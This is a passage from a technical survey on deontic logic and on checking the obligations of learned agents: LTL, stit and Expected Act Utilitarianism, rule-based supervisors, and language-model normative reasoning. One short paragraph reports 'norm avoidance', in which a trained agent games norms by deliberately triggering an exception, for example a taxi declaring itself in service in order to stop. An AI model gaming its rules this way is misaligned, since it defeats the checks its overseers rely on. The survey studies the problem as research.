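An LTL specification also still applies, in one sense, after it is violated. If a model checker finds a run that breaks G (sign ⇒ stop), the engineer keeps the formula and repairs the car. The formula serves as a norm because of how the engineer uses it, even though it contains no operator for "ought". Many norms can be checked this way, but checking becomes harder when one rule refers to what another permits or forbids.

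Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, constructs such a case from a fictional privacy act based on Australian law:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the illegal collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

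Suppose an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information, and later destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the offence of collecting personal information. But the organisation never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was still a violation.

Governatori translates prohibitions with G ("always") and permissions with F ("eventually"). These operators are related as obligation and permission are, since G *p* is equivalent to ¬F¬*p*. Under this translation, the organisation's run satisfies every formula. The third rule, for example, becomes "if the organisation never collects personal information, it never collects medical information". This is true of any run in which the organisation collects personal information, whatever it does with medical information. Governatori takes the example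 as a reason to doubt that temporal logic can represent real norms.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is wrong, because permission to do something doesn't mean that it will eventually happen. Instead, they sort the possible runs with three ordinary LTL formulas, shown here with words in place of the original letters.

| Type of run | Formula |
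|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G (order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
| Weakly compliant | F (¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G (¬order ∧ personal ⇒ F destroy) ∧ G (¬order ⇒ ¬medical) |
| Violating | F (¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy))) |

Every run satisfies exactly one of the three, and the organisation's run is correctly classified as violating.

This refutes the claim that LTL cannot pick out the violations, but someone has to interpret the act before writing the formulas. The third rule depends on a permission, while the LTL version refers to a court order, because only a court order gives permission under this act. If a new law also allowed collection with consent, the engineer would have to change every formula that mentions a court order, including the parts about medical information. In a logic with a permission operator, the engineer could add one rule and leave the third unchanged.

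Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently found another way to do without a separate deontic operator. They added a proposition *d*, "all normative demands are met", to the ordinary logic of necessity. O*p* then means that *d* necessarily implies *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this explains what obligation is, since *d* already seems to contain the idea of obligation.

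Real duties also involve time. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of having to submit a paper before a deadline, and describes combining a deontic logic with a temporal or action logic as a common approach. The formulas in the table set no deadline for destroying the information, so no finite record could prove that the organisation had failed to destroy it. Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would set a time limit.

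### Stit logic and the dominance ought

Standard deontic logic doesn't represent who has to act. A stranger ought not to bring it about that your child is disciplined, and also ought not to bring it about that your child is not disciplined, because neither is the stranger's business. If *p* means that your child is disciplined, then in standard deontic logic these obligations become O¬*p* and O¬¬*p*, which contradict each other. Stating both consistently requires an operator for what an agent brings about.

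Stit logic (short for "sees to it that") provides one. It describes the future as a tree whose branching points are called moments and whose complete branches are called histories. An action *K* is the set of histories that remain possible after the agent takes it. The formula [α cstit: *A*] means that agent α sees to it that *A*, which is true if *A* holds in every history in the action that α takes. (The "c" refers to the logician Brian Chellas.) When the robot in the first section takes the short way, it sees to it that it leaves the fork, but not that it reaches the goal, because it may fall into the pit.

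The philosopher John Horty added obligation by giving each history a value. Action *K* dominates action *L* if, whatever the other agents do, every history possible under *K* is at least as good as every history possible under *L*, and the reverse is not true. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. Under Horty's dominance ought, an agent ought to see to it that *A* if every optimal action guarantees *A*.

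Shea-Blymyer applies this to the fence. The agent can build no fence (value 9), a white fence (8) or a fence of another colour (7). The only optimal action is to build no fence, so the agent ought to see to it that there is none. For the conditional obligation, the logic compares only histories with a fence. Those with a white fence have the highest value, so if there is a fence, it ought to be white. Both obligations hold even if the agent builds a fence, because they depend on the available actions and not on the one the agent takes.

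But if every available action leads to a fence, the optimal ones do too, so the agent ought to see to it that there is a fence. The original obligation disappears when the agent can no longer comply. Shea-Blymyer considers this a flaw, because people can reason about norms they cannot meet.

Dominance also gives little guidance when the outcome is uncertain. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) discusses a well-known puzzle in which ten miners are trapped in shaft A or shaft B, nobody knows which, and water is about to flood the shafts. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. If we treat the location as another agent's choice, no action dominates another, because each shaft is the better one to block in one of the two cases and blocking neither is never the worst. All three actions are therefore optimal, and the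 rescuers have no obligation to choose any particular one. But if both locations are equally likely, blocking one shaft saves five miners on average while blocking neither saves nine, and most people would say the rescuers ought to block neither.

### Expected Act Utilitarianism

Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU) replaces dominance with expected value. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define the quality of an action *K* at a moment *m* as

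*Q*(*K*) = Σₘ′ Pr(*m′* | *m*) · max *Q*(*K′*),

where the sum covers the moments *m′* that can follow *K*, and the maximum is over the actions *K′* available at *m′*. If no further choice remains, *Q*(*K*) is the average value of the histories in *K*, weighted by their probabilities. The optimal actions are those with the highest *Q*. The formula ⊗[α cstit: *A*] means that α ought to see to it that *A*, and it is true if every optimal action guarantees *A*. The content *A* can be a PCTL formula, so an obligation can concern the probability of a future event.

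In their example, an agent at moment *m* chooses between *K₁* and *K₂*. *K₂* has a quality of 7.5. *K₁* leads with certainty to a second moment, *m′*, where the agent chooses between *K₃*, with a quality of 7.0, and *K₄*, with a quality of 6.8. The quality of *K₁* is the larger of these, 7.0, so *K₂* is the only optimal action at *m*. *K₂* leaves two histories open, and a proposition *B* holds in both. The agent therefore ought to see to it that *B*.

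Another proposition, *H*, holds in only one of the two histories, so the agent has no obligation to ensure *H*. But that history has a probability of at least 0.5 under *K₂*, so the agent ought to see to it that *H* has a probability of at least 0.5.

If the agent takes *K₁* anyway, it violates its obligation to ensure *B*. At *m′*, the optimal action is *K₃*, which guarantees a different proposition, *A*. The agent now ought to see to it that *A* and is no longer obliged to ensure *B*.

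Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also change the value of the one history in *K₃* from 7 to 10. *K₁* then has a quality of 10 and becomes optimal at *m*. The agent still has no obligation at *m* to ensure *A*, because it could take *K₁* and then choose *K₄*, which does not guarantee *A*. This is awkward because *Q*(*K₁*) is already calculated on the assumption that the agent will choose the best action later. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore define a strategic obligation, ⊗[α s-stit: *A*], which holds if every optimal policy guarantees *A*. With the changed value, the agent has a strategic obligation to ensure *A*.

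This version suits reinforcement learning, where an agent normally follows one policy throughout. Unrolling an MDP from its initial state gives a tree of moments, and the value of each history is its discounted sum of rewards. The optimal actions in the tree are then the optimal actions in the MDP.

### Having an obligation and meeting it

Makarova and Abbas distinguish between having an obligation and meeting it. An agent has an obligation if its optimal policy produces a Markov chain that satisfies the PCTL formula inside the ought operator. It meets the obligation if it acts optimally. A learned policy may not be optimal, so an engineer has to examine both the optimal policy and the learned one.

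The robot at the fork illustrates the difference. The formula P≥0.95(¬pit U goal) holds if the robot takes the long way and fails if it takes the short way. With a reward of 10 for the goal and nothing for the pit, the short way is worth 7.2 and the long way about 6.9. A penalty of 6 for the pit lowers the short way to 6.72 and the long way to about 6.76, which makes the long way optimal.

| Reward for the pit | Optimal way | Does the robot have the obligation? | If it takes the short way | If it takes the long way |
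|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | short | no | it violates no obligation of this kind | it satisfies the formula without having to |
| −6 | long | yes | it violates its obligation | it meets its obligation |

An ordinary check of the robot's policy against the formula gives the same result in both rows, because the formula's truth doesn't depend on the rewards. EAU can also express whether the robot ought to satisfy the formula.

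### Does duty come from reward?

The first row of the table also shows the main objection to EAU. Without a penalty for the pit, the optimal policy reaches the goal with probability only 0.9. By the definition, the robot then ought to see to it that its probability of reaching the goal safely is below 0.95. Nobody would call this a duty, and it follows from a reward that someone designed for a different purpose.

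Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give a more realistic example, a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital. The drone receives 10 points at the hospital and loses one point everywhere else, so the optimal policy takes the shortest route. The designers also want it to avoid a children's playground with high probability. If the drone's duties came from this reward alone, it would have a duty to avoid the playground only if the optimal policy happened to do so.

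Makarova and Abbas reply that the agent has two rewards, an explicit reward *R* that represents its mission, such as fast delivery, and an implicit deontic reward *R*_d that represents its norms. The agent's obligations come from maximising *R*_d. Among the policies that are optimal for *R*_d, the agent should choose the one that earns the most under *R*. The drone can then have a duty to avoid the playground even though *R* doesn't include it.

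Nobody has written down *R*_d. Makarova and Abbas instead have the designer state the norm as a formula and restrict the agent to policies that satisfy it. They cite results showing that, for some LTL requirements, no reward based on individual states can ensure that the best policy satisfies the requirement, and they suspect the same is true of PCTL. If so, deontic value would have to be assigned to whole histories, which would require a criterion for ranking them. A logical formula is the obvious criterion, but the formula was supposed to follow from the values. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that this circularity seems to make a deontic utility unnecessary, which contradicts the basic premise of stit oughts.

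Their reply prevents a badly chosen mission reward from creating absurd duties. But the duty then comes from the designer's formula, and the utility no longer explains it. Makarova and Abbas mention a stit logic by van Berkel and Lyon that does not use utilities. Cignarale keeps them but follows the linguist Daniel Lassiter in using moral value instead of personal utility. This avoids confusing duty with self-interest, but someone still has to supply the moral values.

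### Rules with exceptions

Defeasible deontic logic starts from explicit rules instead of values. A defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless a stronger rule that also applies supports the opposite. The privacy act can be written as four rules:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden. Anyone who violates this must destroy the information unread.
2. If there is a court order, collecting personal information is permitted. This overrides rule 1.
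3. Collecting medical information is forbidden.
4. If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information. This overrides rule 3.

The organisation has no court order, so rule 2 doesn't apply and rule 1 forbids it from collecting personal information. It violates that prohibition and then compensates by destroying the information. Since it has no permission under rule 2, rule 4 doesn't apply, and collecting medical information violates rule 3. If it had a court order, rule 2 would override rule 1, and rule 4 would then override rule 3. Representing a new law that allowed collection with consent would take only one more rule like rule 2.

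The logic has to distinguish exceptions from compensation. Prakken and Sergot add a rule to the cottage example that there may be a fence if the cottage is by the sea. A fence at a seaside cottage violates nothing, because the exception overrides the ban. A white fence at an inland cottage satisfies the contrary-to-duty rule but still violates the ban, so the owner still has to pay any fine. Some researchers have treated contrary-to-duty rules as exceptions that override the primary obligation. Prakken and Sergot object that the inland fence would then no longer count as a violation. Governatori avoids this mistake by classifying compensated violations as legal but less than ideal.

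In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) introduce another rule-based logic, in which the same action can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. Each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the decision whose violations have the lowest total weight. If two promises conflict, it would break the less important one. They also criticise logics that rank worlds, such as the dyadic ones, for having trouble with factual detachment, the step from "if there is a fence, it must be white" and "there is a fence" to "there must be a white fence".

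The choice between EAU and defeasible rules depends partly on what makes a norm hard to apply. Governatori's rules contain no probabilities, so they can't be used to decide whether a 4% risk of crossing the playground is acceptable. EAU can express a limit on that risk, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's version has no operator for conditional obligation and no priorities between norms. An engineer checking a robot against the privacy act would therefore have to work out the exceptions before writing the formula, as with LTL.

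## How are the obligations of learned agents checked today?

Researchers have built tools for logics that derive duties from values and for logics that start from explicit rules. A value-based tool finds the best actions or policies and passes them to an ordinary model checker. A rule-based tool applies the norms to an agent's actions one at a time, during training or while the agent operates. Both kinds of tool use symbolic reasoning to determine what the norms require, and a learned checker would have to imitate or replace that reasoning.

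### Dominance obligations of a self-driving car

*Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) presents the first model-checking algorithm for Horty's dominance ought. The algorithm checks a transition system in which every transition has an action and a weight. A fixed rule computes a run's value from the weights along it, for example by taking their discounted sum or the smallest weight. If each weight is the time left before a collision, the smallest weight measures how close the run comes to one.

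To decide whether an agent ought to see to it that *A*, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. For each available action, build a version of the system in which every run begins with that action.
2. Compute the highest and lowest values that runs of this version can have.
3. Discard an action if its highest value is below the lowest value of some other action. The remaining actions are optimal.
4. For each optimal action, use a model checker to test whether *A* holds on every run. If it does for all of them, the agent has the obligation.

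Suppose a car can yield, cruise or cut in, with values from 6 to 9 for yielding, 5 to 8 for cruising and 1 to 4 for cutting in. The algorithm discards cutting in because its highest value is below the lowest value for cruising. The ranges for yielding and cruising overlap, so both are optimal, and the car ought to avoid a collision at the next step only if both actions guarantee that it will.

The running time grows exponentially with the length of the formula, as in ordinary model checking. Conditional obligations take longer because the algorithm has to examine every way the condition could come true. If each state has three outgoing transitions and the condition takes ten steps to settle, the algorithm may have to examine 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ten-step paths.

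Shea-Blymyer and Abbas implemented the algorithm in Python, with nuXmv as the model checker, and applied it to a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. They also formalised part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Intel proposed for self-driving cars, and found that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident.

The first result for the controller was that the car has no obligation to avoid collisions, except in the state where it has safely abandoned the manoeuvre. This is because another driver could hit the car whatever it does, and in this logic an agent ought to ensure only what its own actions can guarantee. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then changed the model so that a collision happens only if the car refuses to yield and the other driver is aggressive. The table gives the verdicts for a car that is passing an entry to the highway.

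| Statement | Original model | New model, yielding is optimal | New model, not yielding is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ought to avoid a collision at the next step. | no | yes | no |
| It may drive assertively. | yes | no | yes |
| It may drive aggressively. | no | no | yes |

The car drives "aggressively" if it deliberately breaks the rule of waiting for the right of way, and "assertively" if it merely doesn't deliberately uphold that rule. In the original model, the answer for assertive driving is "yes" whatever the weights, because every run from that state obeys the rule. The car has no choice about obeying it, so nothing it does counts as deliberately upholding it.

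The last two columns differ only in the weights, so an engineer can create or remove a duty by changing them. The effects can be hard to foresee. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas made considerate cruising the optimal action, an ambulance with the same controller lost its permission to leave the highway early.

### Strategic obligations of a trained agent

The 2024 paper by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas moves from dominance to the expected values of EAU, and from single actions to whole policies. Its first algorithm checks whether an agent in an MDP has a given strategic obligation:

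1. Solve the MDP to find the optimal policies.
2. Form the Markov chain that an optimal policy produces.
3. Check the PCTL formula inside the obligation on that chain.

The agent has the obligation if the formula holds under every optimal policy. For the robot at the fork, with a reward of −6 for the pit, the first step shows that the long way is optimal. The second step gives the chain for that route, and the third gives a probability of 0.968 that the robot reaches the goal safely. The robot therefore ought to ensure a probability of at least 0.95 of doing so.

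Ties complicate the first step. If two actions are equally good in each of 20 states, there are about a million optimal policies. An engineer can avoid listing them by deleting every non-optimal action and using a PCTL tool to compute the lowest probability over the remaining policies.

A policy network for a continuous environment has no finite MDP to solve, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use DAC-MDPs ("deep averagers with costs"), which are finite MDPs built from recorded experience. To estimate what an action does in a state, a DAC-MDP averages the outcomes of the *k* most similar recorded cases, often using a neural network's internal representation to measure similarity. It subtracts a penalty from the reward when those cases are not very similar. They tested the check on DAC-MDPs and small gridworlds, with models of up to tens of thousands of states. Unlike Gross and Spieker's method, this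 check doesn't need to run a network at every state, because a DAC-MDP already lists its transitions.

### If the abstraction is wrong

The verdict is exact for the DAC-MDP but not for the environment it approximates. Suppose that on the long way, the robot's real probability of falling into the pit is 0.04, not 0.02, and its probability of returning to the fork is 0.36. Its probability of reaching the goal safely is then 0.6/0.64, or about 0.94, which is below the threshold.

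The same error also affects whether the robot has the obligation at all. With the real probabilities, the long way is worth only about 6.47, so the short way is optimal. The short way doesn't satisfy the formula either, so the robot no longer has the obligation. The check would report an obligation that the robot doesn't have and approve a policy that violates the formula. In an ordinary check, a wrong model can cause only the second mistake, because the specification doesn't depend on the model.

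Averaging over a few cases estimates rare dangers poorly. With *k* = 5, every estimated probability is a multiple of 0.2. If the real probability of falling is 0.04 and the five cases are independent, there is an 82% chance that none of them includes a fall, and the DAC-MDP then treats the action as perfectly safe. Because EAU derives duties from rewards, the penalty for unfamiliar cases could also give an agent a "duty" to avoid a place merely because the data contain few visits to it.

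Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe DAC-MDPs as accurate abstractions of neural policies. An engineer can test part of that claim by running the policy many times in the real environment and bounding its failure rate statistically. This can show whether the policy satisfies the formula often enough, but not whether the policy is optimal. Optimality matters here because whether the obligation exists depends on which policy is optimal.

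### Rerouting the drone

The second algorithm in the 2024 paper modifies a reference policy to meet an obligation. For example, suppose the drone that should avoid the playground flies from its depot to a junction, where it chooses one of three routes to the hospital. As before, it receives 10 points at the hospital and loses one everywhere else. On the first leg, the wind blows it over the playground with probability 0.05 whatever it does. The designers require a probability of at least 0.9 that it reaches the hospital without crossing the playground.

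| Route from the junction | Reward still to come | Probability of avoiding the playground, from the junction | The same, from the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9 | 0.70 | 0.665 |
| River | 7 | 0.92 | 0.874 |
| Ring road | 5 | 1 | 0.95 |

The direct route earns the most reward but fails the requirement. Only the ring road meets it, and that route earns four points less. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that working with the logical formula makes such trade-offs more transparent than adjusting the reward does. A penalty for the playground could produce the same route, but the designers would have to find its size by calculation or trial and error.

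A policy that chooses at random could do better. If the drone took the river route with probability 0.65 and the ring road otherwise, it would avoid the playground with probability 0.9006 and earn 6.3 points on average. Makarova and Abbas consider only policies that pick one fixed action in each state, which excludes random choices like this one.

### Improving a policy within a constraint

Makarova and Abbas start from a policy that already meets the requirement and then raise its reward:

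1. Find a first policy by maximising the probability that the formula holds.
2. In each state, compute the probability that the formula holds if the agent takes a given action now and follows the current policy afterwards. Keep the actions for which this is at least the threshold.
3. Switch to the action with the highest expected reward among those, if that improves the policy.
4. Repeat until a full pass over the states changes nothing.

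Makarova and Abbas prove only that this kind of policy improvement, when subject to a constraint, reaches a local optimum, which is a policy that no change in a single state can improve without violating the constraint. Without the constraint, the same method finds the best policy of a finite MDP.

The algorithm can return a policy far worse than the best one that meets the constraint. In a grid with six states, the best such policy had a value of 78.71. The algorithm started from a policy with a value of 14.64 that differed from the best one in only one state. But it considered a different state first and made a change there that raised the value to 26.03, and no later change raised it further.

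To escape such traps, the algorithm can choose a random permitted action with probability ε. Makarova and Abbas ran it 100 times at each of several values of ε. On the same grid, with a harder constraint that also required the robot to avoid a hazard, the best value, ε = 0.4, led to the global optimum in 42 of the 100 runs. At much higher values, the policy often failed to settle.

The proof also wrongly assumes that every permitted change keeps the policy within the constraint. Step 2 computes the probability from the state where the change happens, but the requirement applies from the initial state. In the drone example, the algorithm begins with the ring road. At the junction, the river route has a higher reward and a probability of 0.92, which is above the required 0.9, so the algorithm switches to it. The probability from the depot is then only 0.874, which violates the requirement.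 Makarova and Abbas checked the final policies in their experiments against the formula, a check that would catch this error. Computing the probability from the initial state before accepting each change would prevent it.

The experiments used only two MDPs, with four and six states, and the reported runs took between 0.05 and 0.16 seconds. Makarova and Abbas found the true optimum by trying every policy. Larger problems have too many policies for this method to measure how much less reward a local optimum yields than the true one. With five actions in each of 100 states, there would be about 10⁷⁰ policies.

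### Supervisors that apply explicit rules

These methods need an MDP with known or estimated probabilities. Neufeld and colleagues instead built a normative supervisor, which checks each action while the agent runs. The supervisor translates the current situation into facts and uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic to determine which actions comply with the norms. They demonstrated it on a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts is forbidden.

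The supervisor handles exceptions and priorities between norms, and an engineer can change the norms without retraining the agent. But the supervisor calls the theorem prover during operation. It also checks only the next action, so an agent could comply at every step and still reach a position where every remaining action violates a norm.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis that builds on Neufeld's later norm-guided agent, describes how that agent chooses its actions. After each training step, the agent receives the ordinary reward and the number of norm violations, and it learns to predict the long-run total of each. When it acts, it discards every action whose expected violations exceed a threshold and picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward. If every action exceeds the threshold, it considers only those with the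 fewest expected violations.

For example, suppose a taxi's expected number of violations is 0.02 if it waits, 0.1 if it turns and 1.3 if it overtakes, and the threshold is 0.2. The taxi can then only wait or turn, however profitable overtaking would be. If violations were just a penalty in the reward, a large enough fare could outweigh them.

Alcaraz also recommends not discounting future violations in tasks of limited length. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen 20 steps later would count as only 0.12 of a violation, and the taxi would classify the action that leads to it as acceptable.

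Once trained, the agent can act on its two predictions without running a theorem prover. But the expected number of violations is a learned estimate, so the agent can break a norm if the estimate is wrong.

### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, replaces the source of the violation signal with a "judge" that advises the learning agent by combining the views of several stakeholders. Each stakeholder has a symbolic model, called an avatar, which lists the arguments the stakeholder considers relevant and which arguments defeat which others.

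One of Alcaraz's examples is a norm against stopping on the road:

- The taxi company's avatar argues that the norm doesn't apply to taxis.
- The same avatar withdraws this exception if the taxi is not in service.
- The police avatar rejects the exception if there is a parking space nearby or if the road is a high-speed road.

Suppose a taxi in service stops on an ordinary road next to a free parking space. The judge accepts the argument about the parking space because nothing defeats it. That argument defeats the exception for taxis, so the norm applies and the judge records a violation. Without the free parking space, the exception would stand and the stop would be allowed.

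The result of this procedure is known in formal argumentation as the grounded extension, and an algorithm can compute it in polynomial time. If two arguments defeat each other, the judge applies a ranking of the stakeholders. If the ranking doesn't settle whether the norm applies, the judge records no violation.

The judge evaluates the outcome of an action after the agent takes it. This makes the avatars easier to write, because they don't have to reason about probabilities, but the agent has to commit violations in training to learn from them. Alcaraz tested two variants of the agent in simulated taxi environments and compared their rewards and violations.

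Preparing the norms takes most of the effort. Experts must write the norms and choose the thresholds for Neufeld's agent, and Alcaraz considers the choice of thresholds arbitrary. The Pinocchio pipeline adds the ARIA algorithm, which extracts exceptions to a norm from data about past behaviour. Someone still has to supply the norm, and mistakes in the extracted exceptions carry over into the judge's verdicts. Stakeholders may also be reluctant to disclose their reasoning to a shared system.

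Even a correct judge can reward the wrong behaviour. Alcaraz calls one such problem norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms, for example by deliberately bringing about an exception. If a taxi could declare itself in service just to stop on the road, the judge would correctly record no violation, and training would reinforce the behaviour. The thesis defines the problem, proposes ways to limit it and tests them on a set of small MDPs. It leaves formal guarantees for the pipeline to future work.

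## What stands in the way of a learned checker for deontic logic?

None of the tools in the previous section trains a network to decide whether a stit or EAU formula holds in a given model. In the 2021 survey, Shea-Blymyer named learning obligations from data as future work. Researchers have since trained a network to learn which moves are permitted and tested how well language models reason about duties. Neither line of work has produced a checker for EAU, but problems that arose in both would also affect such a checker.

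### Learning which moves are permitted

In standard deontic logic, an act is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world, so a checker has to know which worlds are acceptable. Usually a person supplies this relation. Sulc (2026), in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, trains a network to learn it. The relation becomes a table of numbers between 0 and 1, in which *A*(*w*, *w′*) is the degree to which *w′* is a permitted next situation after *w*. A statement φ is then obligatory in *w* to the degree

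min over *w′* of min(1, 1 − *A*(*w*, *w′*) + φ(*w′*)).

A forbidden situation (*A* = 0) contributes 1, so it doesn't affect the minimum. A fully permitted one contributes the truth value of φ.

In Sulc's example, a car waits at a red light. It may keep waiting (degree 1), drive off once the light is green (0.9) or drive through on red (0.6). The rule "if the light is red, the car does not move" is true in the first two situations and false in the third. The three terms are therefore 1, 1 and 0.4, and the rule is obligatory only to degree 0.4. Training treats the missing 0.6 as a loss and lowers the permission to drive through on red to about 0.03. (It uses a smooth version of the minimum, so that every entry in the table can change.)

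The loss would also be zero if the network forbade all three moves, because everything is obligatory when nothing is permitted. Sulc therefore also trains for seriality, which here means that at least one move is always permitted.

A larger experiment covers 216 situations near a pedestrian crossing, in which a car can stay or advance. Under the hidden norm, a car may enter the crosswalk only on green, with no emergency vehicle around and no pedestrian closer than 3 metres, and it must not stop there. The network learns from 300 simulated drivers who obey the norm, but about 81 situations never occur in their journeys. It also receives one written rule, which forbids a car from being on the crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it.

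| Method | Violations flagged, pedestrian on crosswalk | Violations flagged, pedestrian 1–2 m away | Compliant waits flagged | Situations with no permitted move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit only the moves observed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81 |
| Network trained on the drivers alone | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| The same, with the rule applied afterwards | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3 |
| Network trained with the rule and seriality | 100% | 29% | 24% | 0 |

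The network trained only on the drivers never flagged a car that entered on green with a pedestrian on the crosswalk, because no driver had met that situation. The written rule corrects this by forbidding the car to enter. Waiting is then the only move left, and seriality requires at least one permitted move, so waiting must be permitted even though no driver demonstrated it.

The full method still missed 71% of the violations with a pedestrian 1 to 2 metres away, a distance the written rule does not cover, and it flagged 20% of the compliant drivers. When Sulc added seriality only as a loss, the network permitted the forbidden move again in three of five runs, so the final version builds seriality into the table. Sulc offers no guarantee for the result, since many relations fit the same data, and nothing in the loss reveals an error in the written rule.

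### Language models and normative inference

A language model doesn't need a table of situations, because it can take the norms as English text. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 640 one-step inferences, such as from "you must" to "you may". GPT-4o did best, solving 84.2% of the problems without examples and 97.0% when the prompt included one solved example of each pattern.

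Without examples, GPT-4o accepted the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" in only 56.7% of cases, but it always accepted the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Part of the inconsistency comes from the wording. In one problem, the permission reads "You can choose to take care of your health", and GPT-4o answered that something obligatory is not a matter of choice. Many English speakers would agree, so labeling the inference as valid is open to dispute.

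Park, Lee and Choi (2025) found in *Deontological Keyword Bias* that language models react strongly to words such as "must" and "should". They added these words to everyday sentences that express no obligation. GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences as deontic and 98% of the altered ones. Adding a negated form, such as "must not", had the same effect. People react to the words too, but less. On a 0-to-5 scale of obligation, they rated the altered sentences 3.33 on average, while GPT-4o rated them 4.90.

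The main prompt asked whether a sentence "is deontic", and a sentence with "must" arguably is, even if nobody has the duty it describes. But the effect persisted when Park and colleagues asked directly about obligation. A checker with this bias would treat any sentence phrased as a duty as stating a real duty. They report that combining solved examples with reasoning reduces the bias. The models in both studies date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about 2026 models.

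### Which logic supplies the labels?

All correct LTL tools give the same verdict on the same system and formula, so any of them can label the training data. Deontic logics, however, differ on which inferences are valid, and some conflict with ordinary speakers' intuitions. For three of their eleven patterns, Ozeki and colleagues chose labels that follow intuition and contradict standard deontic logic.

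| Inference | Standard deontic logic | Benchmark label |
|---|---|---|
| From "you must post the letter" to "you must post it or burn it" | valid | invalid |
| From "you may eat cake" to "you may eat cake or cookies" | valid | invalid |
| From "you may go to Japan or France" to "you may go to Japan" | invalid | valid |

These patterns account for 160 of the 640 problems. A program that implemented standard deontic logic perfectly would therefore score 75%, less than GPT-4o scored without examples. On problems like the one about the letter, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 40% to 100% when the prompt included a solved example. The model apparently needed only one example to infer which convention the benchmark used.

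Labels also depend on how a logic treats violations, such as whether it is still obligatory for the holiday cottage to have no fence once it has one. A logic by Carmo and Jones has separate operators for what ought to be so ideally and what ought to be so given the violation. EAU gives a single answer for each moment, and an agent that has made the wrong choice may lose its original obligation. A training label of "obligatory" or "not obligatory" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the logic and the kind of ought.

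The choice of logic also affects how often a proof succeeds. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) had language models translate 103 short arguments, many of them about medical ethics, into four different logics. The theorem prover Isabelle/HOL then tried to prove each conclusion. If a proof failed, the language model received the failed step and revised the explanation, up to three times.

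GPT-4o did best with KD (standard deontic logic), obtaining proofs for 77.67% of the arguments. KD has a built-in axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted, while ordinary first-order logic needs this as an extra premise. With first-order logic, GPT-4o made fewer syntax errors and did better on commonsense arguments, but it obtained fewer proofs overall.

A proof shows that the conclusion follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas mean the same as the English text or that the logic with the most proofs is the right one for ethics. An engineer could train a network to imitate any of the four logics, but the network's accuracy would measure only how well it imitates the chosen logic.

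### Logs show only the actions taken

An EAU obligation depends on a comparison between actions, including those the agent never takes. Suppose the agent with the choice between *K₁* and *K₂* always takes *K₂*. Its log shows that *B* always happens, but not whether *K₁* would have been worse. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the agent ought to ensure *B* or merely happens to.

The traffic experiment has the same difficulty. The simulated drivers never wait at a green light when no pedestrian is near, although the norm allows it. A norm that forbade such waiting would produce the same journeys, so no amount of this data could distinguish the two norms. Sulc trains the network to treat as forbidden the moves that drivers did not take in the situations they visited, and none of the models learned that this waiting is permitted.

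Logs of well-behaved agents also contain few violations, but contrary-to-duty obligations apply only after a violation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check one such obligation for their drone. At first, the drone ought to be at a checkpoint at the next step with probability at least 0.7. If it slips towards the playground instead, it ought to return to its starting point with probability at least 0.6. They check this by forcing the drone to make the wrong move and running the exact checker from the state it reaches. An engineer with a model can create as many violations as they need, whereas a log includes only those that happened.

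### A small value error can reverse the verdict

EAU obligations depend on which actions are optimal, so a learned checker has to compare the actions' values correctly, either explicitly or implicitly in its weights. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's example with *K₁* and *K₂* shows the problem, although they do not analyse errors in learned values.

*K₂* has a quality of 7.5 and guarantees *B*. *K₁* has a quality of 7.0, which comes from a single history, and does not guarantee *B*. If a network overvalues that history by 0.5, both actions are optimal, and the obligation disappears because only *K₂* guarantees *B*. With any larger error, *K₁* becomes the only optimal action.

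In general, let *g* be the highest quality among the actions that guarantee *A*, and *b* the highest among those that don't. The agent ought to see to it that *A* exactly when *g* is greater than *b*. If every estimate is within ε of the true quality, the verdict is certain to be correct only when *g* and *b* differ by more than 2ε. In the example they differ by 0.5, so ε must be less than 0.25.

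The gap can be much smaller. For the robot at the fork, with a reward of −6 for the pit, the long way is worth about 6.76 and the short way 6.72. An error of 0.02 in each value, about 0.3%, can reverse the order. The network's values would then imply that the robot has no duty to reach the goal safely with probability 0.95. Most engineers would consider a value network with an average error of 0.3% excellent, but the average error does not measure how small the gaps are.

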